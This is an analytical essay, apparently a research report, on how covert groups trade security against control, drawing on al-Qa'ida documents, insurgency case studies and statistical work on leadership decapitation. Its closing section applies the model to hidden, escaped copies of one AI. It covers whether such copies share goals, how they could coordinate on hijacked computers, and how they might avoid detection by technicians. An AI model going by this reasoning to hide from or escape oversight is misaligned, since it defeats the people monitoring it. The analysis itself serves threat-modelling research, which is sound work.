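Five years later, Bin Laden made similar complaints about several groups. In a 44-page letter from the second half of 2010, he told his aide Atiyya that their allies' mistakes had cost the jihadis the sympathy of many Muslims. Classical Islamic law allows a commander to risk killing bystanders only in rare circumstances, and Bin Laden thought that regional groups had come to take that risk routinely.

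Bin Laden wanted Atiyya to draft a memorandum for the regional leaders to accept formally. They would have to consult al-Qa'ida's central leadership before acting, control their men, and apologize when they killed bystanders by mistake. If they refused to apologize, Bin Laden would do it for them. He also wanted to centralize their publicity.

Lahoud and colleagues report that al-Qa'ida's leaders disagreed about how to handle these groups. Adam Gadahn, an American who advised Bin Laden on publicity, wanted al-Qa'ida to disown those that used its name without consulting it. An unnamed writer, in another letter, wanted to bring more groups in. Bin Laden preferred to keep sending them advice without offering formal membership. In one letter, Atiyya and another al-Qa'ida leader threatened the head of the Pakistani Taliban with public measures unless his group stopped its indiscriminate attacks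 on Muslims.

The letters are good evidence that Bin Laden had little control over these groups, but weaker evidence that secrecy was the reason. Before 2001, al-Qa'ida trained and worked with other groups without trying to command them. A member of Jemaah Islamiyah compared the relationship to a business affiliation and said al-Qa'ida had "no authority over us." His group had its own money and men. Regional groups began pledging allegiance to al-Qa'ida or using its name only after it lost its sanctuary in Afghanistan. Bin Laden could withhold his public blessing, but he had few other ways to punish the groups. Lahoud and colleagues think he may have hoped to trade that blessing for obedience.

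After losing many senior people in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2010, bin Laden told Atiyya that those who remained should put safety first, even if that slowed their work.

### Attacking at the wrong time

The Islamist revolt in Syria provides the fullest account of operatives acting before their movement was ready. The Muslim Brotherhood opposed the government of Hafez al-Assad, and some of its leaders directed the struggle from abroad. A more radical group, the Fighting Vanguard, did much of the fighting. In 1979 the Vanguard decided alone to attack an artillery school in Aleppo, and it killed cadets there, including many fellow Sunnis. The Brotherhood denied any involvement and condemned the attack, but the government still responded with great violence.

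The fighting ended in February 1982 in Hama, a city of 180,000 people, where more than 4,000 government troops fought the Vanguard and the Brotherhood from house to house. The Combating Terrorism Center estimates that about 5,000 civilians and insurgents and more than 1,000 soldiers died. The army had also entered Hama in the 1960s after a campaign of assassinations, so the rebels had already seen how the state responded to provocation.

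A Harmony database document that the centre attributes to the jihadi strategist Abu Mus'ab al-Suri reports that field commanders were often cut off from headquarters, and that even those with good intentions acted against its plans. The leaders abroad stayed safe but could do little to direct the fighting.

This looks like the security-control tradeoff, but the movement also made avoidable mistakes that left it with less security and less control than it could have had. Its communications were insecure, and captured members knew too much about everyone else. The centre argues that better communications would have given the leaders more control with no loss of security.

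The cause of the disagreement is also uncertain. Shapiro uses Syria to show what happens when leaders and operatives have different information. *Harmony and Disharmony* uses the same document to show how isolation distorts a cell's judgement. The two sides also quarrelled over politics. When the Brotherhood's leaders abroad allied with the Iraqi government, the Vanguard's leader declared anyone who supported the alliance an infidel. Case histories like this one can establish that operatives defied their leaders, but seldom establish the reason.

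The IRA had similar trouble at times when its leaders wanted fewer attacks. Its active service units, made up of combat specialists, repeatedly pressed for more.

By October 2003, senior leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah had decided to make Poso, a district in Central Sulawesi, Indonesia, a refuge and a centre for preaching. Local members had their own reasons for fighting and attacked Christians there. The attacks brought in the authorities, and Poso was no longer useful as a refuge.

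Leaders can also get the timing wrong. In June 2002, al-Qa'ida member Abd-al-Halim Adl wrote a letter attacking Bin Laden's leadership. After a run of setbacks from East Asia to Morocco, he wanted the group to stop and regroup, arguing that every further operation abroad would bring more pressure on it. If he was right, more control by its leaders would have made al-Qa'ida's position worse.

### Quarrels over money

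L'Hussein Kherchtou belonged to al-Qa'ida's cell in Nairobi when the group bombed the American embassy there in 1998, and he later testified for the prosecution. He turned against al-Qa'ida because he considered the spending of his team's senior members un-Islamic and close to embezzlement. Jamal al-Fadl, by contrast, fled after stealing from the group himself. Kherchtou might have stayed if the leadership had looked more closely at his team's accounts.

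The Combating Terrorism Center examined data on 366 members of al-Qa'ida and allied groups and found that financiers survived more often than operatives, which supports Shapiro's claim that handling money is safer than carrying out attacks. Of the 32 financiers and logisticians whom governments removed between January 2001 and December 2003, only one died. When Singapore broke up a Jemaah Islamiyah cell in late 2001, the 13 people who had helped prepare an attack received two years in prison, while those who had only raised funds went free but could not leave the country. These figures don't show that people who handle money care less about the cause.

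Theft became a political problem for al-Qa'ida in Iraq. In December 2004, the group published the names of people who had taken part in "mugging and looting", disowned them and promised to expel anyone who exploited Muslims for money. Later internal rules required anyone who received funds to sign twice, once for the money and once for how he had spent it.

Rules of this kind may work so well that they seem unnecessary. Some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah required members to report their travel expenses and never had any trouble with corruption. Shapiro points out that the members may have been honest, or the reports may have kept them from corruption.

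### When a group splits

Jemaah Islamiyah began to split after its first bombing in Bali, in 2002. Some members thought the time was right for terrorist attacks, while others thought violence was hurting the group's long-term aims. Noordin Mohammad Top led a faction that wanted to continue the attacks. During a 2004 dispute over the meaning of jihad, a commander in the group's main military wing refused to help him, but Noordin carried on. According to Shapiro, writing in 2008, Noordin's faction had carried out all of the group's major attacks since the 2002 bombing.

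Each side presumably became easier to lead once it no longer had to satisfy the other. But the members who thought violence was counterproductive had lost any say over the people committing it. People who did not follow the group's internal politics would still have blamed Jemaah Islamiyah as a whole.

Irish republicans faced the same problem. The IRA produced at least five splinter groups after the mid-1970s. One of them, the Real IRA, killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998. The outrage ruined the Real IRA's support and hurt the larger republican movement.

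### Why they keep files

In October 2007, coalition forces raided a site near Sinjar in Iraq, close to the Syrian border, and captured records from a branch of al-Qa'ida in Iraq, which by then called itself the Islamic State of Iraq. Shapiro analysed 109 of the documents, including 44 pledges signed by fighters and 43 reports on personnel, equipment and money. The personnel reports gave fighters' names, when they arrived, what work they would do and, for those who left, the reason and who had given permission.

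The leaders knew that such a list could destroy a group whose members depend on anonymity. In one memo, they told local commanders to send in weekly reports and keep no copies because of the security risk.

Shapiro argues that the group kept records despite the risk because they were useful. Reports let leaders see where the money and the men were going. Having to file them also showed subordinates what the leaders cared about. A man who had to account for every payment, for example, learned that waste would get him into trouble. The records could also persuade outsiders that the group was honest. In September 2006, its financial administrator witnessed a departing leader's summary of the group's activities. Shapiro sees this as part of an effort to look disciplined to a local population that had begun to turn against the group.

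He also used the documents to test his model's prediction that leaders will give up more security for control when their political aims require more care in choosing targets. Local support had begun to fall in the summer of 2006, so the group needed to choose its targets more carefully, and its paperwork should have increased if the model was right.

The group's paperwork became more detailed and standardized from late 2006 into 2007. A report for October 29 to December 21, 2006 grouped spending under broad headings such as guest houses and salaries. A report for the 15 days from January 27 to February 10, 2007 listed every payment with its recipient and purpose. Notes on personnel were informal in October and November, typed in December and on a standard form by January. In May 2007, the group's media office asked for a signed application from every soldier who had not yet sent one in.

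This is a real test because Shapiro developed the theory before the documents became available. But he could date only 37 of them with reasonable certainty, and he warns that they are not a random sample. He adds that translators used to government offices may have made the group sound more bureaucratic than it was. The trend could also have another explanation. The group declared itself a state in October 2006, just as the sequence of reports begins, and a self-declared state might adopt official forms whatever it thought of its operatives.

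The files also show how hard the leaders tried to exert control, but not how much control they had. Bin Laden's letters suggest they had too little, since he kept urging other groups not to repeat the mistakes made in Iraq.

Al-Qa'ida produced a lot of paperwork in Afghanistan. One document summarized in *Harmony and Disharmony* devotes nine pages to the group's internal organization, including the commander's qualifications and the duties of five committees. Guests at one of its guest houses needed special permission to stay longer than a day and a half.

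### Three comparisons

In his book, Shapiro compared groups that took part in the same conflict. These groups faced roughly the same government pressure, so differences in control among them were more likely to have some other cause. For each conflict, he focused on one factor that varied among the groups.

| Conflict | Groups | What differed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1878–1909 | anarchists, Socialist Revolutionaries, Social Democrats | uncertainty about which attacks would help the cause | more uncertainty, more control |
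| Northern Ireland, 1960s–2003 | Provisional IRA, Ulster Volunteer Force, Ulster Defence Association | discrimination | more discrimination, more control |
| Israeli-Palestinian conflict, 1989–2005 | Fatah, Hamas | preference divergence | more divergence, less control |

Marone finds the case studies well researched and rich in evidence of how the dilemma works. Some of the evidence in Shapiro's earlier paper also supports this. David Ervine, the former bomb-maker, recalled that leaders of the Ulster Volunteer Force left some "very heinous and counterproductive activities" unpunished because they needed their members' goodwill. Hamas's political leaders could never enforce their preferences about violence, which Shapiro counts among the reasons the Oslo peace process failed.

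These examples show that leaders lacked control, but they cannot show that the reason he gives explains why one group had more control than another. With two or three groups in each conflict and no numerical measure of control, a critic could usually explain the result by some other difference between the groups.

Shapiro concedes that the Provisional IRA appears to contradict his framework. Between 1976 and 1979 it reorganized its military operations into cells, set up a unit to police its own members and created a separate command for the north. A 1977 staff report gave the purpose as reducing security risks while keeping enough operational control. Shapiro acknowledges that the IRA became safer and more efficient "without a huge drop in control", but he argues that it had adopted new "organizational technology" and that such innovations seem rare among terrorist groups. Marone asks what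 counts as such technology and whether it is rare.

The reply is reasonable as economics. *Harmony and Disharmony* plots the tradeoff as a line showing the most control a group can have at each level of security. A better way of organizing moves the whole line outwards, so the group can gain both. A badly run group, such as the Syrian rebels, is below the line and could also improve both. But if every group that improves both is explained as having either innovated or been badly run before, no such group can count against the theory. To make it testable, Shapiro would need to say in advance how much control a given kind of organization allows.

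### The September 11 attacks

Al-Qa'ida's attacks on the United States in September 2001 seem to refute the idea that covert groups cannot control complicated operations. The leaders were in Afghanistan and the plot drew on a cell from Hamburg, yet the operatives did what their leaders wanted. According to McGahan's summary, Shapiro replies that al-Qa'ida's safe haven in Afghanistan made it "the exception that proves the rule", and that terrorist groups can no longer carry out attacks on that scale.

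Al-Qa'ida's later history mostly supports him. In the late 1980s and 1990s it had worked in the open, with training camps and guest houses. It lost those after the American invasion, and over the next year and a half it also lost several of the people who had organized its attacks and training. Its leaders allegedly met in northern Iran in November 2002 and decided that al-Qa'ida could no longer exist as a hierarchy. Eight years later, Bin Laden was struggling to get regional groups even to consult him.

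But the hijackers had to work outside the safe haven that protected their leaders. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that al-Qa'ida paid for their preparations in instalments, and the operatives asked the leaders for more money when they ran out. Small, frequent payments gave the leaders a better idea of what their men were doing, but each one required another transfer and more communication that the authorities might have noticed. Al-Qa'ida therefore accepted less security in return for more control, much as the theory predicts, and the authorities did not stop the plot in time.

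A haven in Afghanistan cannot explain that part of the plot's success, so governments elsewhere must also have been looking less hard than they did later. Al-Qa'ida lost the haven at almost the same time as those governments began looking harder, so its decline after 2001 does not show how much the haven alone had mattered. The haven also had not kept al-Qa'ida's operatives abroad in line. The quarrel over money in Nairobi and Zawahiri's rebuke to the cell in Yemen both happened while al-Qa'ida's leaders were safe in Afghanistan.

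Shapiro's reply is more convincing as a claim about centrally controlled attacks than as reassurance about terrorism in general. In March 2004, bombers killed 191 people in Madrid. Spanish and American officials looked for links to al-Qa'ida's leaders and found only tenuous ones. The bombers had organized the attack in eight weeks, inspired by Bin Laden but needing no orders from him.

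## Statistical studies of groups, leaders and networks

Case histories cannot show how often covert groups lose control of their operatives. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many groups, mostly in databases of attacks compiled from news reports. These databases seldom record what a leader ordered, so researchers rely on what outsiders can see, such as whether a leader is alive, how a group is organized and whom it attacks.

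### Strikes that killed and strikes that missed

Comparing a group before and after its leader's death can mislead, because governments choose when to strike, and may do so when the group is becoming more violent or is already losing. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) addresses this by comparing American drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a leader with strikes that targeted one but failed to kill him. In some of the failed strikes, the leader had already left or was only wounded. If luck decides who survives, the groups whose leaders lived show what would have happened to the other groups had their leaders also lived.

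Rigterink read accounts of 443 strikes between 2004 and 2015. News reports named a leader as the target in 137 of them, but American officials have a reason to exaggerate the importance of people they have killed. She therefore counted only leaders who also appeared in a Stanford University project's profiles of militant groups. That left 45 strikes on five of the thirteen groups in her data, and 15 of those strikes killed their target.

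She then counted each group's attacks worldwide, month by month, and adjusted for lasting differences between groups and for trends that affected all of them. Groups committed 48% more attacks in the second month after a hit than after a miss, 70% more in the third and 53% more in the sixth. In the other months the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and it disappeared after the seventh. Groups averaged about seven attacks a month after a miss. In an earlier version of the paper, Rigterink put the increase at 29 attacks per group over six months, or 43%.

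Loss of control is only one possible reason for such an increase, so she tested it against three others.

| Explanation | What should follow a hit | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | more attacks on civilians, more attacks that the group does not claim, splits and infighting | all four |
| Loss of capacity | small, easy attacks in place of large ones | no sign of this |
| A show of strength, or revenge | prompt, claimed attacks on soldiers and Americans | more claimed attacks and more on military targets, but no sooner, and no more on Americans |
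| Anger over civilian deaths | more attacks after strikes that killed civilians | no sign of this |

The results are weaker evidence of loss of control than they appear. The average group in her data committed 5.07 attacks a month, of which 5.06 count as attacks on civilian targets, so her finding that attacks on civilians rose is almost the same as her finding that attacks rose. Attacks on military targets, which leaders presumably wanted, rose by 70 to 80% in the same three months.

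The increase in unclaimed attacks is better evidence, because a leader who did not authorize an attack has a reason to deny it. In 2007 the Pakistani Taliban's leader denied responsibility for bombings that his own men had probably carried out. The data on infighting include only forty incidents, and Rigterink advises caution about them.

Her main result also depends on what counts as al-Qa'ida. She attributes 1,849 attacks to it, but its central organization and its South Asian branch committed only 44. Its branches in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa committed most of the rest. If she leaves those branches out, the increase after a hit disappears, and she accepts that readers who reject her grouping may have to conclude that the strikes did not change the number of attacks.

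Rigterink includes the branches partly because al-Qa'ida's leaders in Pakistan at least tried to control them. But Bin Laden's letters suggest he had little success. If the leaders had little control over the branches, killing one of these leaders could not have reduced that control much.

The theory also predicts that groups with strong central control will change most, since other groups have little control to lose. Rigterink found the largest increases for al-Qa'ida and the Afghan Taliban, the two groups she classes as centralized. However, only one of the 15 hits killed a Taliban leader, and six killed al-Qa'ida leaders, so the problem of the branches applies here too.

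Rigterink's comparison of hits and misses is weak evidence about the security-control tradeoff itself. In Shapiro's models, leaders give up control because sending messages has become dangerous, and a leader who has just survived a strike has a strong reason to stop sending them. Rigterink cites evidence that leaders in the tribal areas gave up communication devices, stopped going to meetings and lost touch with operatives for months. Yet she found no change in the number of attacks after a miss.

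Perhaps these leaders were already so cautious that a narrow escape made little difference. In any case, she mainly measured the effect of replacing an experienced leader with a new one, which could also harm an organization that had no need to hide.

### Whom groups attack after a strike

Rigterink was partly retesting *Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017), which compared militants' choice of targets after successful and unsuccessful targeted killings and found more attacks on civilians after the successful ones. Target choice tests the theory more directly than a count of all attacks does, since leaders often object to the choice of victims more than to the violence.

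Their data on drone strikes had serious gaps. According to Rigterink, their source grouped several Taliban organizations under one name and reported no failed strikes on leaders after 2011. They therefore had to treat all the groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one and end their analysis in that year. With only one series of attacks, anything else that changed over that period could be mistaken for an effect of the strikes. Rigterink shows that this is a real danger, because drones hit their targets more often as time went on.

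Abrahms still defends the finding. In May, he told the Associated Press (2026) that violence against civilians spikes after targeted killings, citing data from Afghanistan, Pakistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories.

### Insurgencies that lost their leaders

In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Johnston seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He studied 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in 90 guerrilla campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Forty-six succeeded, and he compared these with the failed attempts.

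A war was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed a leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, since in an average year only about 9% of the wars ended and the government won about 5%. Insurgents also carried out 50% to 80% fewer attacks, although this result is clear only after Johnston adjusts for the region and the method of attack.

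Luck played a part in who survived. In 1996, Russian agents allegedly hid explosives in a car that was to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his plans changed and he travelled with another driver. But luck may not explain everything. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64% of the time, compared with 29% for bombs, and a government that can raid a leader's camp may already be close to winning.

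Johnston's main estimates hardly change when he adjusts for the method. He also shows that successes and failures happened in similar countries, with similar terrain and numbers of soldiers, although the successes were in somewhat more populous countries. None of these characteristics measures who was winning at the time.

Johnston also relied on news reports to find failed attempts, which governments may hide. He replies that insurgents like to publicize them. Missing failed attempts would bias his result only if they were more common at turning points in a war, when he thinks reporters pay most attention.

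### How both results can hold

Rigterink and Johnston studied different wars and measured different things.

| | Rigterink | Johnston |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2004–2015 | 1975–2003 |
| Groups | militants based in Pakistan's tribal areas | insurgencies in 90 campaigns |
| Leaders removed | 15, of whom two had ever been first in command | 46, all top leaders |
| Means | drone strikes | mostly combat, shootings and raids |
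| Change measured over | months | the year of the attempt |
| Main result | more attacks for some months | more wars end, with fewer attacks |

Losing a leader may cause some groups to collapse and the surviving groups to become more violent. Suppose 100 equally active groups lose their leaders and 27 collapse as a result. The remaining 73 could each commit 37% more attacks before the total rose above its earlier level. Rigterink's main estimates imply a 36% increase in attacks, averaged over the months after a hit. The two sets of groups differ too much for this to be more than an illustration, but it shows that the results do not contradict each other.

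The groups in Pakistan were probably also harder to destroy. Pakistan's government had little presence in the area where the drones killed leaders, so it was poorly placed to exploit the confusion. The governments Johnston studied were fighting the insurgents on the ground, and he believes that removing a leader works best as part of a wider campaign. He cites Sri Lanka, where the authorities twice captured Rohana Wijeweera, who led a communist uprising. Wijeweera's commanders could not carry out the operations he had planned, and the uprising failed both times.

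Older groups seem to survive the loss of a leader better than young ones, and Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, thinks this helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Al-Qa'ida and the Afghan Taliban were both at least ten years old when Rigterink's data begin. Price also argues that terrorist groups are especially vulnerable to losing a leader because secrecy makes it harder for a successor to take over. If he is right, a group that limits what its members know about one another may be safer day to day but more likely to collapse when its leader dies.

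The number of attacks is a poor test of the tradeoff because, as Rigterink points out, a loss of control should produce more violence only if operatives want more of it than their leaders do. She cites a study of over 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States, which found that leaders were less inclined to violence than followers. *Militant Leadership and Terrorism in Armed Conflict* argues that formal military training makes leaders less willing to use terrorism, so the effect of losing a leader may depend on his background.

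Research since 2022 has begun to examine what a leader does for the group. *Targeting Quality or Quantity?* (2022) argues that top leaders hand operations over to lower-ranking ones because running them is too dangerous. This delegation is roughly what the tradeoff would predict, and it suggests why killing a senior figure might leave a group still able to attack but less restrained. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022), in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, matched records of alliances between militant groups with records of leaders' removal. They found that an alliance was more likely to end when one of the groups lost its leader, especially if he had founded the group. Personal trust between leaders may be hard to pass on to a successor.

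### Centralized and decentralized groups

Attacks on civilians often strengthen a government's resolve, so it is not obvious why groups commit them. In Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), Abrahms suggested that lower-ranking members often make the decisions, and that they have stronger reasons than their leaders to attack civilians. He and Philip Potter call this a leadership deficit.

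In *Explaining Terrorism*, Abrahms and Potter found that militant organizations in their sample from the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked a centralized leadership. They also found that militants in Afghanistan and Pakistan chose their targets much less carefully after drone strikes had weakened their leadership. They argue that the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, turned to terrorism during the uprising that began in 2000 because pressure on its leaders allowed low-level members to do what they already wanted to do.

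According to a summary of the research by Stam and Potter (2013), in *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, which covered more than a hundred organizations, attacks on civilians were just as common when leaders had difficulty sending tactical instructions to the rank and file as when there was no leader. Whether a leader can communicate with operatives seems to matter more than whether the group has a leader.

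But this part of the research compares different organizations, which may also differ in other ways. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, found that a country's wealth, its political rights and the durability of its government help determine how groups organize. Those conditions could also affect whom the groups attack. A repressive government, for instance, might force a group to decentralize and also provoke its members into revenge on civilians. Causation could also run the other way, since a group that kills civilians may attract a harsher response that destroys its leadership.

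In *Organizing for Resistance*, Heger, Jung and Wong (2012) used data on more than 19,000 attacks and found that hierarchical groups carried out deadlier attacks. They argue that a hierarchy lets members specialize, makes orders clear and holds people responsible for results. They found the same pattern in the history of ETA, whose structure changed greatly over several decades.

This is compatible with Abrahms and Potter's findings, since a well-organized group may plan deadlier attacks while a badly controlled one chooses its victims with less care. Both results suggest that central control helps leaders get the violence they want.

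Heger and colleagues may not have measured control. They had no direct information on how most groups were organized, so they inferred hierarchy from whether a group had bases and took part in non-violent activities. A group with bases and a political or charitable wing is also likely to be larger, richer and safer. In Shapiro's account, a safe haven lets a group have more control with less loss of security. The deadlier groups may therefore have faced only a mild tradeoff, in which case the study offers little evidence about groups that face a severe one.

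### Mapping who knows whom

In 1993 the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed the networks behind three price-fixing conspiracies among American manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment. They concluded that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency. But turbines are complicated to price, so the conspirators had to exchange more information, and the turbine conspiracy was more centralized than those for switchgear and transformers.

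Executives with more contacts in a conspiracy were also more likely to be found guilty. They had more colleagues who could testify against them. This supports the assumption in some network models that well-connected members run a greater risk. However, all three conspiracies came from one industry and all were exposed, so they cannot show what a successful conspiracy looks like.

Valdis Krebs, a network analyst, used newspaper reports to map the ties among the 19 hijackers of September 11. He reported in a 2002 article that a message between two hijackers would have taken 4.75 steps on average through their long-standing contacts, which is high for such a small group. The average would have been 5 if the 19 had formed a ring, and just under 2 if they had communicated only through one central member. Some hijackers on the same aircraft had no close connection to each other.

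Meetings during the preparations added a few temporary connections, which brought the average down to 2.79. The group seems to have accepted less security for a short time to coordinate. This fits the tradeoff well, but it is a single plot, and Krebs could map it only because the attack had made every member's name public.

In 2007, Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit compared Krebs's map of the hijackers with a drug-trafficking network in Montreal. Much of the traffickers' communication passed through a core group, while the hijackers were more spread out. They attribute this difference to how soon each group had to act. Traffickers need regular deliveries to make money, so they cannot wait long between them. Terrorists can prepare for months or years, which allows them to communicate more slowly and safely.

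That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison has only one network on each side. The data on the hijackers came from news reports and the data on the traffickers from police wiretaps, so some of the difference could be due to how the contacts were recorded.

The British suffragettes allow a comparison within one movement, because they began with public protest and later turned to arson and other secret attacks. In 2012, Nick Crossley and his colleagues studied records of arrested women and found that the network became sparser and less centralized as the campaign became more covert, broadly as the theory suggests. Growth could explain part of this, since nobody can know everyone in a larger movement. The authorities were also jailing leading members, which would make the network less centralized whatever the members intended.

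In 2011, Scott Helfstein and Dominick Wright traced how several terrorist attack networks developed and found little sign of the expected tradeoff, in which members give up efficient contact for safety. This may be because people planning an attack rely on friends and relatives who already know one another. Police can easily unravel such a close-knit group, but its members may be less likely to inform and may need fewer messages to agree on a plan. If so, the number of connections will not show how much security the group has given up.

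### What the data leave out

In most of these studies, investigators or journalists collected the evidence about connections, and their methods can change the apparent shape of a network. Suppose a group has six members who all talk to each other, making 15 connections. If the police tap one member's telephone, they hear only his five. He then appears to be the center of the group, though he is no more central than anyone else. A second tap would reveal four more connections and leave six undiscovered.

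Databases of attacks have a similar weakness. Newspapers may not know who carried out an attack, and Rigterink had to leave out attacks with no known perpetrator. She estimated that if strikes on leaders had no real effect, newspapers would have to report every attack after a hit but only about 65% of attacks after a miss to produce even one of her three significant results. Reporting bias is therefore unlikely to explain her main finding, though it could explain some of the smaller differences in her data.

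The choice of groups is a more serious problem. Researchers can study only groups that did something noticeable or were caught. Price, for example, counts a terrorist group as politically relevant only if it has carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. This rule excludes countless tiny groups, but it also excludes groups that failed early, perhaps partly because of poor security or poor control.

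Leaving out groups that failed can make security and control appear to trade off even when they don't. Suppose security has nothing to do with control in a set of 100 covert groups. Twenty-five are good at both, 25 are good only at security, 25 are good only at control, and 25 are bad at both. The groups that are bad at both collapse before anyone hears of them. Among the 75 that remain, half of the secure groups have good control, but all of the insecure ones do. A researcher who saw only those 75 would conclude that security comes at the expense of control.

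If the 25 groups that are good at both security and control also avoid detection, the researcher will see only groups that have one or the other. The data will then fit a tradeoff perfectly, even though no tradeoff exists.

This problem affects comparisons between groups more than comparisons of hits and misses, which follow the same groups over time. But every leader in Rigterink's comparison of hits and misses was visible enough for the United States to find him and for researchers to know his name. Leaders who stayed completely hidden may have run their groups differently.

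Almost none of the data measures control directly, which would require comparing what leaders ordered with what operatives did. Instead, Abrahms and Potter use the presence of a centralized leadership, Heger and colleagues use bases and non-violent work, and Rigterink uses unclaimed attacks, splits and infighting. Each of these can change for reasons unrelated to control. For instance, Schubiger argues in *One for All?* that insurgent groups become more likely to split when a government attacks the civilians they claim to represent. A split after such attacks therefore does not necessarily mean that the leader could no longer reach his operatives.

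### How strong the evidence is

The statistical evidence for the tradeoff is weaker than one might expect from the number of studies. The best-supported finding is that militants attack with less restraint when their leadership is weak. Abrahms and Potter, Abrahms and Mierau, and Rigterink all found signs of this. However, all three studies rely at least partly on the same drone campaign in Pakistan, and Rigterink's main estimate depends on including al-Qa'ida's distant branches, so together they are much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

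Johnston's work on insurgencies and Heger and colleagues' work on lethality also provide fairly good evidence that leaders affect what groups can do. The argument depends on this, because a leader whose orders made no difference would lose nothing by staying silent. But leaders would matter just as much in an ordinary army.

The claim that leaders lose control because communication is dangerous has had the least testing. The finding about leaders who cannot get instructions to their members comes closest, but it is a correlation across groups that may differ in many other ways. The hijackers in Krebs's study behaved as the theory predicts, while the attack networks in Helfstein and Wright's did not. The captured documents remain better evidence for this claim than the statistics, because they sometimes show a leader worrying that a record is dangerous and demanding it anyway.

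None of these studies can distinguish between operatives who have different goals than their leaders and operatives who have different information. An unclaimed bombing looks the same in a database whether the bomber rejected his leader's policy or had never heard of it.

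## What changes when the operatives are copies of one AI

Copies of one AI start from the same weights, so they may have the same goals, while human operatives often have different ones. If the copies still failed to act together, differences in information would be a more likely reason than differences in goals.

A limited search found no one who has applied Shapiro's models to copies of an AI. Several authors have discussed whether copies would act together, but mostly without asking what the copies would have to give up to stay hidden.

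### Whether copies want the same thing

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about liability for AI agents, points out that an AI's goals depend on its instructions, users' requests and accumulated memories as well as its weights. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, which raises the question of whether they and the original are one agent or eighteen. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes a future model running as millions of copies with the same weights, each able to work independently on an unrelated task.

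Escaped copies might be more alike than that. In Palisade's experiment, each new copy received the same prompt as the one before it. But even identically worded goals can conflict if they contain the word "my" or "me". *Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Likewise, two copies that each want "everything to me!" disagree about who should get it.

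*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones. Teammates who win or lose together have identical goals, while two people competing for a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals.

Suppose two copies are on a hijacked computer that can run only one of them. If both want as many copies as possible to survive, it doesn't matter to either which one stops. If each wants to be the one that survives, they are in conflict, even though their weights are identical. A copy that cares about finishing "my task" might similarly hold on to a processor that another copy needs more. So the chance of disagreement, ρ in Shapiro's model, could be close to zero for aims about the world and very high for a copy's aims about itself.

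It is unclear whether an AI's goals would depend on its own identity. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, has no strong view on this, but he notes that developers often run copies of a model on different groups of computers during training. An AI with that history may have less reason than a person to care about one particular instance of itself.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that five openly available models regarded an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of their answers. After training on 1,200 short dialogues that said the model was its weights, the figure rose to 70%. After training on dialogues that said the model was a single running process, it was zero, and the models became 52 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to end that process. These were choices in imaginary scenarios, but they suggest that sharing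 weights does not make copies identify with each other.

A selfish AI might still have a reason to make its copies less selfish. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes this argument about emulations, which are software imitations of particular human brains. If emulation A is about to be copied into B and C, and cares equally about both, it will prefer that each copy also care equally about both. This requires A to think of the problem before it is copied and to know how to change what its copies want.

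### The earlier example with nearly identical goals

Suppose the copies do share an aim about the world, and one of them acts as leader. In the earlier example, the first operative had a 30% chance of disagreeing with the leader about the target, and a replacement had a 10% chance. For copies, suppose the chances are 1% and 0.5%, so that ρ is 0.01 and ρ₂ is 0.005, and leave everything else as it was. The highest security cost that the leader should accept for sending an order, according to Shapiro's security constraint, is then

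ρ(s + b(1 − δ(1 − ρ₂))) = 0.01 × (2 + 10 × 0.204) ≈ 0.04

The limit for the human group was 1.44, about 36 times the limit for the copies. At a security cost of 1, the human leader sent an order, but the leader of the copies would stay silent. The first attack would still hit the right target 99% of the time, and the leader's expected payoff over the two rounds would be 17.88, compared with 16.92 for sending the order.

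The leader could therefore have nearly complete control over the copies without giving up security. This is the best argument that hidden copies would escape the tradeoff, and it depends entirely on the assumption that a copy that isn't communicating will usually do what the leader wants.

The model also assumes that a replacement is someone new, which fits people better than copies. A leader can replace a human operative who prefers the wrong target with someone who thinks differently. But if a copy prefers the wrong target because of something in its weights, another copy with the same weights will probably prefer it too. ρ₂ would then be close to 1 instead of 0.005, and dismissing the copy would achieve little.

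A 1% chance of disagreement may mean something different for a large group of copies than for a large group of people. If a hundred people choose independently, about one will go wrong on average. In the extreme case where the copies' choices are perfectly correlated, there is instead a 1% chance that all hundred go wrong together. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a group that could survive one bad attack might not survive a hundred.

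### What a copy does not know

Copies of an AI would start with much the same preferences and ways of interpreting evidence. But once they were running on different computers, they would have different information, which in Shapiro's account is enough to make them want to do different things. What each copy had read could also affect how it interpreted what it read next.

Suppose two copies in the same company's network both want as many copies as possible to keep running. One reads an e-mail saying that technicians will inspect its server on Friday, so it moves to another machine on Thursday. The other has learned that the technicians are watching for large transfers, so it stays where it is. Each choice makes sense given what that copy knows, but the transfer sets off an alarm and the technicians find both.

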